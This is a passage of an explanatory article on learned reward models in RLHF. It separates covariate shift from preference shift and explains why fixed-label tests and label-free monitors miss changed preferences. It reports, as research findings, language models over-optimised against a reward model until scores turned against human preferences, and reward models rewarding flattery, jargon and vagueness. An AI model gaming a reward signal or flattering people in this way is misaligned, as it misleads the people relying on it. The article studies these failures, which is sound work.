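# Covariate shift and preference shift in testing learned reward models

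## What does a reward model learn, and what can change after it is trained?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. People cannot read every response that a large language model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores in place of further human judgements. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

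Reward models are seldom used under the same conditions they were trained in. Users send new kinds of prompt, the language model begins to write differently, or the people it now serves want something that the original raters did not. Statisticians distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in how those inputs are judged. A developer whose reward model does badly in a new setting needs to make the same distinction, because the remedy for one does little for the other.

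### From comparisons to scores

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an OpenAI project that shows each step in training a language model to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. From about three million posts that included a short summary by the poster, the researchers kept 123,169. They gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the poster and the model in training, and paid labellers to compare two at a time and pick the better one. A preference pair consists of a prompt (here a post), two responses and a label for the winner. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons.

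The researchers decided that a good summary conveys the post faithfully to someone who can read only the summary. They could not do all the comparisons themselves, so they hired labellers to apply that standard. In an earlier, similar project, labellers had favoured summaries that copied passages from the text, and the resulting model's output pleased the labellers but disappointed the researchers. The rater verdict is the response that the available raters choose. The correct verdict is the response that is better by the standard the raters are supposed to apply, whether or not they can tell. The two verdicts can differ on difficult material.

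To keep labels consistent, Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a chat room and monitored agreement throughout. On a subset of the comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Since even the researchers, who set the standard, disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs, it makes sense to describe raters by a probability. The labelling rule is the probability that raters label each response as the better one, given the prompt and both responses.

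To turn such labels into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response *a* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *a*), and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of preferring one response to the other. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write it as

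P(*a* preferred to *b* | *x*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding five points to every summary of a post would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the summaries people wrote of their own posts averaged zero.

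Their reward model started as a language model that could already summarise. They added a final layer that outputs a single number, ran the model on both summaries in each pair, and adjusted its parameters to minimise the average of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)). This penalty is about 0.13 when the labelled winner scores two points higher than the loser, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. A summary's quality affects the penalty only through the labels. If the labellers like long summaries, scoring long summaries highly lowers the penalty, so the model will learn to do that.

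This recipe is still in use. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes the same Bradley–Terry fit, and according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most pipelines still train one reward model on everyone's pooled preferences. Newer variants include generative reward models, in which a language model produces or explains the judgement.

Reward models are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the fraction of held-out preference pairs in which the model gives the labelled winner the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. The size of the lead does not affect the result, so a winner ahead by a tiny margin counts as much as one ahead by three points. An accuracy of 100% is not a realistic ceiling because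 raters disagree. If they split 70 to 30 on a pair, no model can match more than 70% of their labels on average.

Developers most often use a trained reward model for reinforcement learning, in which they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They can also have the language model write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. LeVine and colleagues mention using the scores to check responses after release.

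Training a language model to maximise a reward model's score can make the score a worse guide to what people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an early version of their reward model, optimising each more strongly than the last. Labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) accordingly warns that a reward model's high accuracy on data resembling its training set does not guarantee that a language model trained against it will behave well.

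### Inputs and labelling rule

All the data that a reward model could meet follow some probability distribution over prompts, responses and labels. Any such distribution splits into two factors:

P(prompt, responses, label) = P(prompt, responses) × P(label | prompt, responses).

P(prompt, responses) describes how often each combination of post and summaries appears. P(label | prompt, responses) is the labelling rule. Under covariate shift, the distribution of prompts or responses changes while the labelling rule stays the same. Under preference shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same, but the labelling rule changes because the raters, their standards or their instructions change. When both the distribution and the rule change, the result is a compound shift.

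Suppose a developer uses the reward model that learned from Reddit posts to score summaries of news articles, with the same raters and the same instructions. This is covariate shift. The raters may well care about different things in a news story than in a post asking for dating advice, but their rule for choosing between summaries hasn't changed, because that rule already depends on the prompt. It would change only if they gave a different answer when comparing the same two summaries of the same text.

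Stiennon and colleagues ran a similar test on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Their reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with the project's labellers on 62.4% of pairs, and their model with 6.7 billion agreed on 66.5%. Two labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time, so the larger model predicted a labeller's choice on these articles about as well as another labeller would have.

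Preference shift occurs when the posts and summaries stay the same but the raters' preferences change. In one Reddit post from the paper, a young man who is taking a girl to the beach on his first real date asks for tips. His own summary mentions the date, the beach, his terror and his question. A model's summary is somewhat longer and adds that the date is tomorrow and that the two of them will cycle there. Suppose the reward model gives the longer summary 1.2 and the shorter one 0.2. From this one-point gap, it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the longer summary, and suppose this is correct for the original raters. If a new group that prefers short summaries picks the longer one only 30% of the time, the reward model still returns the same two scores because the text hasn't changed, and its prediction is now badly off.

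The numbers in this example are invented, but the situation is ordinary. Stiennon and colleagues note that a shorter or a longer summary may be better, depending on how one trades brevity against coverage. Their reward model also favoured longer summaries more than its own labellers did. When labellers improved a summary with an edit that shortened it, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Raters who cared more about brevity would favour the shorter summaries that this model already tended to underrate.

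A labelling rule can also change without anyone changing their mind. If 60 of 100 raters prefer the longer of two summaries and 40 prefer the shorter, the best-fitting reward gap between the summaries is about 0.4 points. That looks like one typical rater's mild preference, but it may not describe anyone in the pool. If the next 100 raters are recruited elsewhere and 60 of them prefer the shorter summary, the labelling rule has changed.

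Human judgements can also change with the instructions labellers receive. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions as a source of variation, along with culture, expertise, fatigue and the design of the labelling interface, and gives the example of a detailed answer that suits one user but seems too verbose to another. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives an example from translation, where professionals with different training may follow slightly different conventions. He also describes the extreme case, in which every label in a two-way choice flips. A reward model with 75% accuracy before such a flip would have 25% accuracy on the same texts afterwards.

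Researchers disagree about how often compound shifts occur. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, thought they were rarer than the pure kinds and impossible to solve at the time. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, assume instead that real shifts mix a change in inputs with a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. The second view seems closer to the truth for reward models, because a developer who trains on one public dataset and tests on another usually changes the prompts, the response-writing models, the raters and the instructions all at once. Measuring how much each change contributes to the resulting drop in accuracy takes a specially designed experiment.

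### Where the terms come from

In statistics, a covariate is an input variable. Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used "covariate shift" for cases where the inputs in the observed data have a different distribution from the inputs for which predictions are needed.

His recollection appears in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), a collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The book gave the field the general term "dataset shift", meaning any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of inputs and outputs. Covariate shift is the simpler case in which only the input distribution changes.

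Researchers had long called the other case "concept drift" when the definition of a class changed over time. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed "concept shift" to match the other terms, and remarked that the 2009 book had not covered it. Michel credits the book with the idea, but the list of shifts in the book's opening chapter doesn't include that term, so Moreno-Torres and colleagues appear to be right. Preference shift is concept shift in data where the label records a preference.

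Papers do not always use the names of these shifts in the same way, so their definitions are a safer guide than their labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that defined covariate shift as a change in the probability of the label given the input, which nearly everyone else calls concept shift. Labels in work on reward models can also be confusing. The "reward shift" in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) is a covariate shift, a mismatch between the data used to train the reward model and the responses the language model later produces. The "preference distribution shift" in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* is a preference shift, since it concerns people whose preferences the model has not encountered.

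### Why the remedy depends on the kind of shift

In the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amos Storkey asks how a ban on smoking in public would affect a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. The ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a model that had that relationship right needs no correction. Similarly, a reward model that reproduced its raters' labelling rule for every possible pair would remain accurate when moved from forum posts to news articles. Under preference shift, even that model would be wrong wherever the new raters differ from the old ones, and training a model further on the old labels only fits it more closely to the old raters' preferences.

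Real reward models are approximations that fit best where the training data were dense, so covariate shift makes them less accurate. Developers can reduce this error by improving the fit on inputs that are common in the new setting. They can train on more varied inputs, labelled by similar raters under the old instructions. They can also reweight the existing data, multiplying the penalty for each training pair by the ratio of its probability in the new setting to its probability in the old, so that pairs typical of the new setting count for more.

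As reinforcement learning proceeds, the language model's responses look less like those in the preference pairs. Ackermann and colleagues correct for this drift by reweighting the pairs. The probability of a pair is the product of the probabilities of the prompt, of each response given the prompt, and of the label. In the ratio of a pair's new probability to its old one, the prompt term cancels because the prompts are the same, and the label term cancels because the raters are assumed to judge as before. This leaves the probability that the new language model writes the two responses, divided by the probability that the old one does. Developers can compute this ratio without collecting new labels. Ackermann and colleagues report better results than standard methods on both a summarisation task and a chatbot task.

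The method relies on the label term cancelling, so it can't correct for a change of raters. If the raters changed, the weight would have to include the ratio of the new labelling rule to the old one, and the new rule can't be known without labels from the new raters.

Statisticians have disagreed about how much reweighting helps, even under covariate shift. It helps only when the model is too simple to capture the true relationship. Storkey suggests that a richer model can do the same job with more computation. Masashi Sugiyama answers that a model can also be too rich for the data, and that choosing between models under covariate shift requires the weights anyway. Arthur Gretton, another contributor to the 2009 volume, found that reweighting made little difference in practice when data were plentiful and the model was well chosen. Ackermann and colleagues assume that a reward model generally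 cannot represent the human standard exactly, which is the condition under which reweighting can help. But very large weights make the estimates unstable, and when the new inputs hardly occur in the old data, Cai and colleagues advise collecting and labelling new examples.

They warn that the old data may be of little use when the labelling rule changes. Their running example is a model that uses demographic information to predict whether someone has a job. It was trained on data from West Virginia and reached 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. Reweighting the West Virginia data can't fix the part of the drop that occurs because people with the same recorded characteristics are more likely to be employed in one state than in the other. Fixing that part requires new data from Maryland or another variable that explains the difference.

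An obvious variable to add to a reward model's input is who is judging, or under what instructions. Part of the preference shift then becomes a covariate shift, in which each kind of rater's preferences stay the same and only the mix of raters changes. The developer still needs labels from each kind of rater to learn those preferences. Without such an input, according to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, handling preferences from people not represented in the model's training data typically requires a new or retrained reward model.

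Collecting new labels does not settle whose preferences a reward model should learn. If half of a forum's readers want short summaries and half want thorough ones, both sets of labels accurately record what people prefer, and someone has to decide which to use. Stiennon and colleagues could treat their own judgement as the standard for Reddit summaries because little was at stake. They wrote that for tasks where people disagree about what good behaviour is, researchers' labels are probably the wrong gold standard, and members of affected groups should help to define good behaviour and do the labelling.

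## What happens to accuracy when prompts or responses change but the labelling rule stays the same?

Reward models generally become less accurate when their inputs change, even if the rule for judging responses stays the same. Researchers measure this with fixed-label tests, which change the inputs but keep the original labels, labellers or answer key. The size of the drop varies widely. Translating the prompts lowered one reward model's accuracy by only two percentage points. Another model had learned to rely on a superficial feature, and it did worse than guessing when that feature appeared in the wrong response instead.

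### Translated and scrambled text

In 2023, LeVine and colleagues tested an OpenAssistant reward model built on DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, and trained on the English summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. LeVine and colleagues machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish or German, and kept the raters' labels for the English originals. The figures for translated text are averages over the three languages.

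| Posts | Summaries | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy over three times as much as translating the posts. The 6.6-point drop removed nearly a third of the model's advantage over random guessing. The choice of language made little difference when everything was translated, with accuracy ranging from 63.5% in German to 65.3% in Spanish.

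The last column concerns the model's confidence, which is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the response the model scores higher. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To compute the calibration error, LeVine and colleagues sorted the model's choices into ten bands by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more choices. Translating the summaries increased this error, while translating the posts slightly reduced it.

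Translation is a shift of one fixed size, so the researchers also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with gradually increasing probability. Accuracy fell as more words changed, and changes to responses again lowered it more than changes to prompts. With a moderate number of changed words in the summaries, calibration worsened because accuracy fell faster than confidence, leaving the model overconfident. With many changed words, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on unaltered text. The translated summaries gave results like those at a word-change probability of around 15%, where the model was overconfident. Low confidence would therefore be least useful to a developer as a warning when the text was only somewhat unfamiliar.

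LeVine and colleagues rightly doubt that the original labels still hold for heavily scrambled text. Once random words have replaced half of each summary in a pair, the one that raters preferred may no longer be the better one. Translation raises the same worry on a smaller scale, because a clumsy translation could spoil the better summary. Some of the measured drop in accuracy may therefore come from labels that are no longer correct.

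Accuracy also fell less than the researchers expected when the posts were completely random, and they conclude that reward models are relatively insensitive to unfamiliar prompts. This is only partly good for a summarisation model. Raters were supposed to reward summaries that conveyed the post faithfully, and a model that still does fairly well without a readable post is probably scoring the summaries largely on how they read.

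LeVine and colleagues tried to detect such shifts by flagging pairs in which the model gives both responses low scores. They measured how often this method ranked a translated pair as more suspicious than an English one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 73% of the time for translated summaries, 63% for translated posts and 77% when both were translated. These rates are too low to rely on, perhaps partly because of how the model is trained. The Bradley–Terry penalty depends only on the gap between two scores, so it does not push both scores down on unfamiliar text.

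More recent reward models show a similar loss of accuracy. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from six language models of one to eight billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4 chose the preferred responses. They then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Average accuracy fell from 75.2% on the original responses to 66.5% on the rewritten ones.

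### Different prompts, different writers

Translation and scrambling are artificial. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, studied shifts closer to those that developers meet, and compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model is the kind described so far. The other kind comes from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The result still implies a score for every response:

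*r*(*x*, *a*) = β × log( π(*a* | *x*) / π₀(*a* | *x*) ).

Here π is the probability that the trained language model writes response *a* to prompt *x*, π₀ is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. A response gets a high score if training made it more likely.

To change only the prompts, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the Reddit summaries and tested them on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The same team of labellers had judged both sets. The explicit model was more accurate on the news articles.

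Another experiment kept the UltraFeedback prompts but replaced the responses with new ones from two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, one of which had been through several rounds of DPO. This resembles the drift in responses during reinforcement learning. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using the dataset's original protocol, so the labelling rule stayed the same, provided that GPT-4 had not changed since. The explicit model again did better.

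The gap also affected language models trained with these scores. After ordinary DPO, answers from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, beat GPT-4's 10.1% of the time, with a correction for length. Lin and colleagues then used each kind of reward model separately to guide two more rounds of training. The rate rose to 11.1% with the implicit reward model and 13.9% with the explicit one.

### Why the implicit models did worse

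The two kinds of reward model generalise differently even though they can share the same starting model, data and penalty. One suggested explanation was that generating a good response is harder than recognising one. An implicit reward model raises a response's score by making the language model more likely to generate it, so it may have to learn to generate good responses before it can score responses accurately.

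Razin and colleagues show that this doesn't follow. To put a correct response δ points ahead, training only has to multiply its probability by e^(δ/β). Suppose that factor is 100 and the original model writes the correct answer one time in a billion. The trained model will score that answer correctly but will still write it only one time in ten million. They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model must find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model could not write a single valid route when used as a language model, but it told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

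Their own explanation concerns tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, a long list of numbers into which the language model condenses the prompt and response. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response. If the hidden representations *h* themselves stay fixed, the change for an explicit model is proportional to

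*h*(other response) · ( *h*(winner) − *h*(loser) ),

where the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The score rises if the other response's representation resembles the winner's more than the loser's. Because these representations largely capture meaning, a paraphrase of the winner benefits too, even if it shares no words with it.

For an implicit reward model, the corresponding formula also depends on which tokens the responses share. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so making one token more likely makes others less likely. Much of the lost probability may come from tokens that would also fit there, including synonyms. Training on a winning response can therefore lower the score of another response that means the same thing.

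In a small experiment, Razin and colleagues used prompts that asked a language model whether it agreed with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which were always labelled as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. Both explicit and implicit reward models learned to rank these responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit models scored about 2%. This is far below chance, so training had led the implicit models to rank reworded agreement below reworded disagreement.

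In more realistic tests, the ranking depended on what changed. The table shows average accuracy for the six language models after training on UltraFeedback.

| Test responses | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models started with higher accuracy and lost more points when responses were reworded, but they were still more accurate than the implicit models. On maths and code, the implicit models were more accurate by ten points. Those problems have correct answers, whereas GPT-4 judged the chat responses more broadly, so the last row may reflect some change in the labelling rule as well as the change in subject.

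Sensitivity to tokens explains the results on reworded responses well. It less clearly explains the results of Lin and colleagues, because explicit models did better there on a shift from Reddit posts to news articles, which looks more like a change of subject than a paraphrase. Razin and colleagues expect that other factors matter too. A developer choosing between the two kinds of model would benefit from testing both on the shift they expect.

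### When a surface feature stops predicting the label

A reward model can also fail because it learned a shortcut. If the better response in the training data usually happens to be the longer one, a model could get most pairs right by counting words. That model would then get most pairs wrong on data where the better response is usually shorter, even though raters would judge every pair as they did before.

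This is a cue shift, and it is a kind of covariate shift. A cue is any surface feature, such as length or a stock phrase. How well it predicts the label depends on two things:

P(label | cue) = Σ P(label | input) × P(input | cue),

where the sum runs over all inputs that contain the cue. P(label | input) is the labelling rule. P(input | cue) describes which prompts and responses the cue tends to appear in, and this can change while the rule stays put. To a model that looks only at the cue, the result is indistinguishable from a change of rule.

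Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, created such a shift deliberately. In their questions, the user tentatively suggests an answer, which is sometimes wrong. The response with the correct answer always won. In the training data, they added the words "Yes, you are right." to 80% of winning responses where the user's suggestion was correct, and to 20% of losing responses where it was incorrect. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the phrase is in the winning response in 80% of the pairs that contain it.

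They then varied these proportions in the test data. At the extreme, they added the phrase to only 10% of the winners and 90% of the losers, so it marked the winner in only 10% of the pairs containing it. The correct answer always won, so the labelling rule never changed. An ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, below the 49% of a model that assigned random scores.

A similar test, in which models classified shoe reviews as positive or negative, produced a larger failure. In training, the positive reviews mentioned colour and the negative ones mentioned size. As Ng and colleagues weakened and then reversed this link, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 31% because it had learned to treat mentions of colour as a sign of a positive review.

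These were small reward models that took their input from BERT, a language model from 2018. A stronger model might learn the correct answer more easily and rely less on the phrase. But the experiments show that a shortcut alone can push accuracy below chance even when the labelling rule stays the same.

As a remedy, Ng and colleagues trained a network to split its description of each text into a part that varies with the cue and a part that doesn't, and gave the reward model only the second part. Worst-case accuracy rose to 63% on the questions and 60% on the reviews. The version they tested only works if developers know the cue in advance. They prove that using several labellers with different habits could in principle reveal unknown cues, because whatever all the labellers respond to is likely to be a real preference. But if every labeller shares the same bad habit, no method of this kind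 can distinguish that habit from a real preference.

### Shortcuts in larger reward models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in reward models that developers might use. It examined four models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on Skywork, a popular collection of preference data. A language model rewrote responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while leaving the rest alone. A second rewrite removed the added feature, so that both responses in each pair were rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided the winner.

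The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of all pairs and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those testing lists.

The models' preference for jargon may have come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have learned a strong preference from this weak pattern. Across the five features in the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 when people judged and +0.36 when a reward model did.

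New raters judged the rewritten pairs, so the labelling rule was not strictly fixed, and differences in taste could explain some of the disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on extra pairs in which the losing response had the unwanted feature. Disagreement fell to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the retrained models now preferred responses with those features less often than people did.

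In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the state of the art at the time, and still found biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and sensitivity to the order of answers.

### What reward models memorise

A shortcut may go unnoticed during training because the model can memorise the exceptions. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this by training the same reward model, based on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on 25 overlapping subsets of a dataset. Each preference pair appeared in 20 subsets and was absent from 5. A pair's memorisation score is

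average P(labelled winner) with the pair in training − average P(labelled winner) without it.

If the model assigns the labelled winner a probability of 90% after training on the pair and 40% otherwise, the score is 0.5. A pair that the model gets right either way scores close to zero.

They did this for two datasets of conversations in which users chose between responses. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models. Community has about 137,000 pairs, and all the responses to each prompt come from the same language model. The researchers annotated each response with 84 features, including length, emotion and whether it complied with the request, and checked which features predicted the scores.

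In PRISM, the most important features were the identities of the language models that wrote the responses. The reward model had learned to score the style of generally popular models higher. When a less popular model wrote the winning response, the reward model did moderately worse if it had trained on that pair and much worse if it had not. Length and compliance followed a similar pattern. The reward model readily picked long or compliant winners in new pairs, but had to memorise cases where users preferred a brief answer or a refusal. Some of the winning responses in the pairs it memorised most were a single word long.

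The exceptions a reward model memorised in training don't help it in a new setting, where every pair is new and it has only the shortcut left. If users there prefer short answers or refusals more often because they ask different questions, accuracy should fall even though the labelling rule is the same. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore recommend testing reward models on user groups or language models that are absent from the training data.

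They also report that reward models memorise easy pairs, in which users strongly preferred one response, when it would be more useful to memorise the difficult ones. This is less surprising for PRISM, because the training objective there included the strength of each user's preference, but the pattern also appeared in Community, where the reward model never received that information. The evidence for all these findings is correlational, and the estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs, but a smaller version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

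One result from Community is harder to interpret. The reward model did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, meant to bring in more people with less schooling, and Verhoeven and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of how the dataset was built. But they found no difference between these users and the rest in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, so it's also possible that these users preferred different responses, which could produce the same drop in accuracy.

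## Why can a test with fixed labels not detect a change in preferences?

A fixed-label test scores a reward model by the old labelling rule. If people in the new setting judge by a different rule, the score doesn't change, because the test doesn't use their judgements. An accuracy of 70% on such a test shows how well the model predicts the original raters' judgements on new inputs, but not how well it predicts those of the new users.

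### The new rule is missing from the score

A reward model chooses whichever of two responses it scores higher. A fixed-label test measures

Σ P_new(input) × P_old(model's choice wins | input),

where the sum runs over all inputs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses. The accuracy that matters to the new users is

Σ P_new(input) × P_new(model's choice wins | input).

Both formulas average over the new inputs, but only the formula for the new users includes the new labelling rule. In the invented example of the beach date, the reward model chose the longer summary, which 73% of the original raters and 30% of the new ones preferred. A fixed-label test would score the model at 73% on that pair.

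Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs of summaries from a new group of readers and has the original labellers judge them. The reward model agrees with the labellers on 700. The readers might have picked the same winners as the labellers, in which case the model is 70% accurate for them too. Or they might have picked the other summary in 200 of the pairs. The developer would have the same posts, summaries, labels and scores in both cases, so no analysis of those records can reveal which case is true.

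*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this argument. Even someone who knows the old distribution of inputs and labels and the new distribution of inputs perfectly can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in the new setting only if a further assumption determines the new labelling rule. Covariate shift is one such assumption, because under it the labelling rule stays the same.

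They also give a case in which two reasonable assumptions conflict. The inputs of two classes form overlapping bell curves, and in the new data one curve contributes a larger share of the inputs. One assumption is that only the mix of inputs changed, so each input has the same chance of belonging to each class as before. The other is that one class became more common, so an input from the overlap is now more likely to belong to it. Both fit the available data exactly, but they imply different error rates for the same classifier. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) likewise argues that when two cases differ only in how the new inputs are labelled, no amount of old labelled data and new unlabelled data is enough to tell them apart.

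### Monitoring without new labels

Developers often monitor a deployed model without collecting labels, for example by tracking its average score, its confidence, or how often it disagrees with another model. These quantities depend only on the inputs, so their distributions stay the same if the inputs' distribution does. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) concludes that no monitor of this kind can detect a pure change in the labelling rule. In its trials, such a change left every monitored quantity exactly the same.

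Garg and colleagues' method for estimating accuracy has the same limit. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The estimate for new data is the share of new examples above that threshold. In their experiments on image and language data, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if a reward model is 70% accurate and only the raters change, 70% of the pairs will still be above the threshold, so the estimate will still be 70%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their method must fail on some kinds of shift.

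A compound shift, in which the inputs and the labelling rule both change, is easier to notice. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs whether or not the labelling rule changed with them. Readers who come to prefer short summaries might also start adding "keep it brief" to their prompts, and a monitor could detect the change in prompts. The developer would still need labels to find out whether the readers' judgements had changed too.

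### How far accuracy could move

It is possible to calculate how much a fixed-label result leaves open. Suppose each labelling rule names one winner per pair. The disagreement pairs, on which the old and new rules pick different winners, make up a share *d* of the test. By the old rule, the model's accuracy is *a* on all pairs and *a*_D on the disagreement pairs. Switching to the new rule turns every right answer on a disagreement pair into a wrong one, and every wrong answer into a right one. The other pairs stay as they were. Accuracy by the new rule is therefore

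*a* − *d* × *a*_D + *d* × (1 − *a*_D) = *a* + *d*(1 − 2*a*_D).

With 70% accuracy by the old rule and disagreement on 20% of pairs, the new accuracy depends on *a*_D as follows.

| Old-rule accuracy on disagreement pairs | New-rule accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 100% | 50% |

If the old and new preference rules differ on 20% of pairs, a model that scores 70% on the fixed labels could score anywhere from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 90% under the new rule. If the rules differ on half of the pairs, the new accuracy could be as low as 20%. It could not exceed 80%, because at most 30% of pairs can change from wrong to right, so at least 20% must change from right to wrong.

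Where a real model falls in this range depends on what the two groups disagree about. If they differ mostly on close calls, the model may already do little better than chance on those pairs, in which case its accuracy will hardly change. If they differ on something the model has learned well, such as the original raters' preference for thorough answers, accuracy will fall by nearly the share of pairs on which the groups disagree. A model that reproduced the old rule perfectly would score 100% on the fixed-label test and 80% against the new users' preferences.

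A fixed-label test can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model A scores 70% overall and 40% on the disagreement pairs, while model B scores 76% and 90%. The developer would choose B, but A's accuracy by the new rule is 74% and B's is 60%. Much of B's lead came from predicting preferences that the new users don't share.

A developer needs *d* and *a*_D to use the formula, and both depend on which item in each pair wins under the new rule. A guess at *d* gives a range, and having the new users label a sample of the pairs would narrow it.

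### What fixed labels hold constant

Researchers fix labels in four ways, which differ in what they control. The simplest is to alter the text of existing pairs and keep the original labels, as LeVine and colleagues did with their translations. This holds each label constant, but applying the original raters' rule to the altered pair could produce a different label. That would happen if heavy scrambling ruined the better of two summaries, as LeVine and colleagues concede it may. A label that has become wrong in this way is not evidence about new preferences, because nobody has judged the altered pair.

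Having the same labellers judge new pairs avoids this problem. Lin and colleagues could use news articles to test a model trained on Reddit posts because one team had labelled both. The labellers' instructions also stay the same unless the project revises them, though their standards may drift over a long project. But if newspaper readers want shorter summaries than the team does, the labels on news articles still reflect the team's preferences.

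A language model or a large reward model can replace human labellers. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 with a fixed protocol to label their new chat responses. Ackermann and colleagues used an eight-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" judge. It labelled the pairs used to train smaller reward models, and later judged the language models trained against those reward models. A judge with frozen parameters applies the same rule every time, which no human team can do. But its quirks count as correct in both training and testing, so a reward model that copies them is scored as correct too.

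Finally, the researcher can use questions with known answers and pick the winner with an answer key. Ng and colleagues did this when they moved the phrase "Yes, you are right." from mostly correct answers to mostly incorrect ones. The answer key keeps the standard of correctness constant, and the test doesn't involve anyone's preferences.

These tests are all good ways to study covariate shift because their labels are fixed, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a change of raters. Fixed labels also make the tests unable to detect preference shift.

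### Error bounds that assume one labelling rule

One might hope that theory could supply a guarantee where experiments cannot. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a well-known bound for models that choose between two labels:

new error ≤ old error + difference in inputs + difference in labelling rules.

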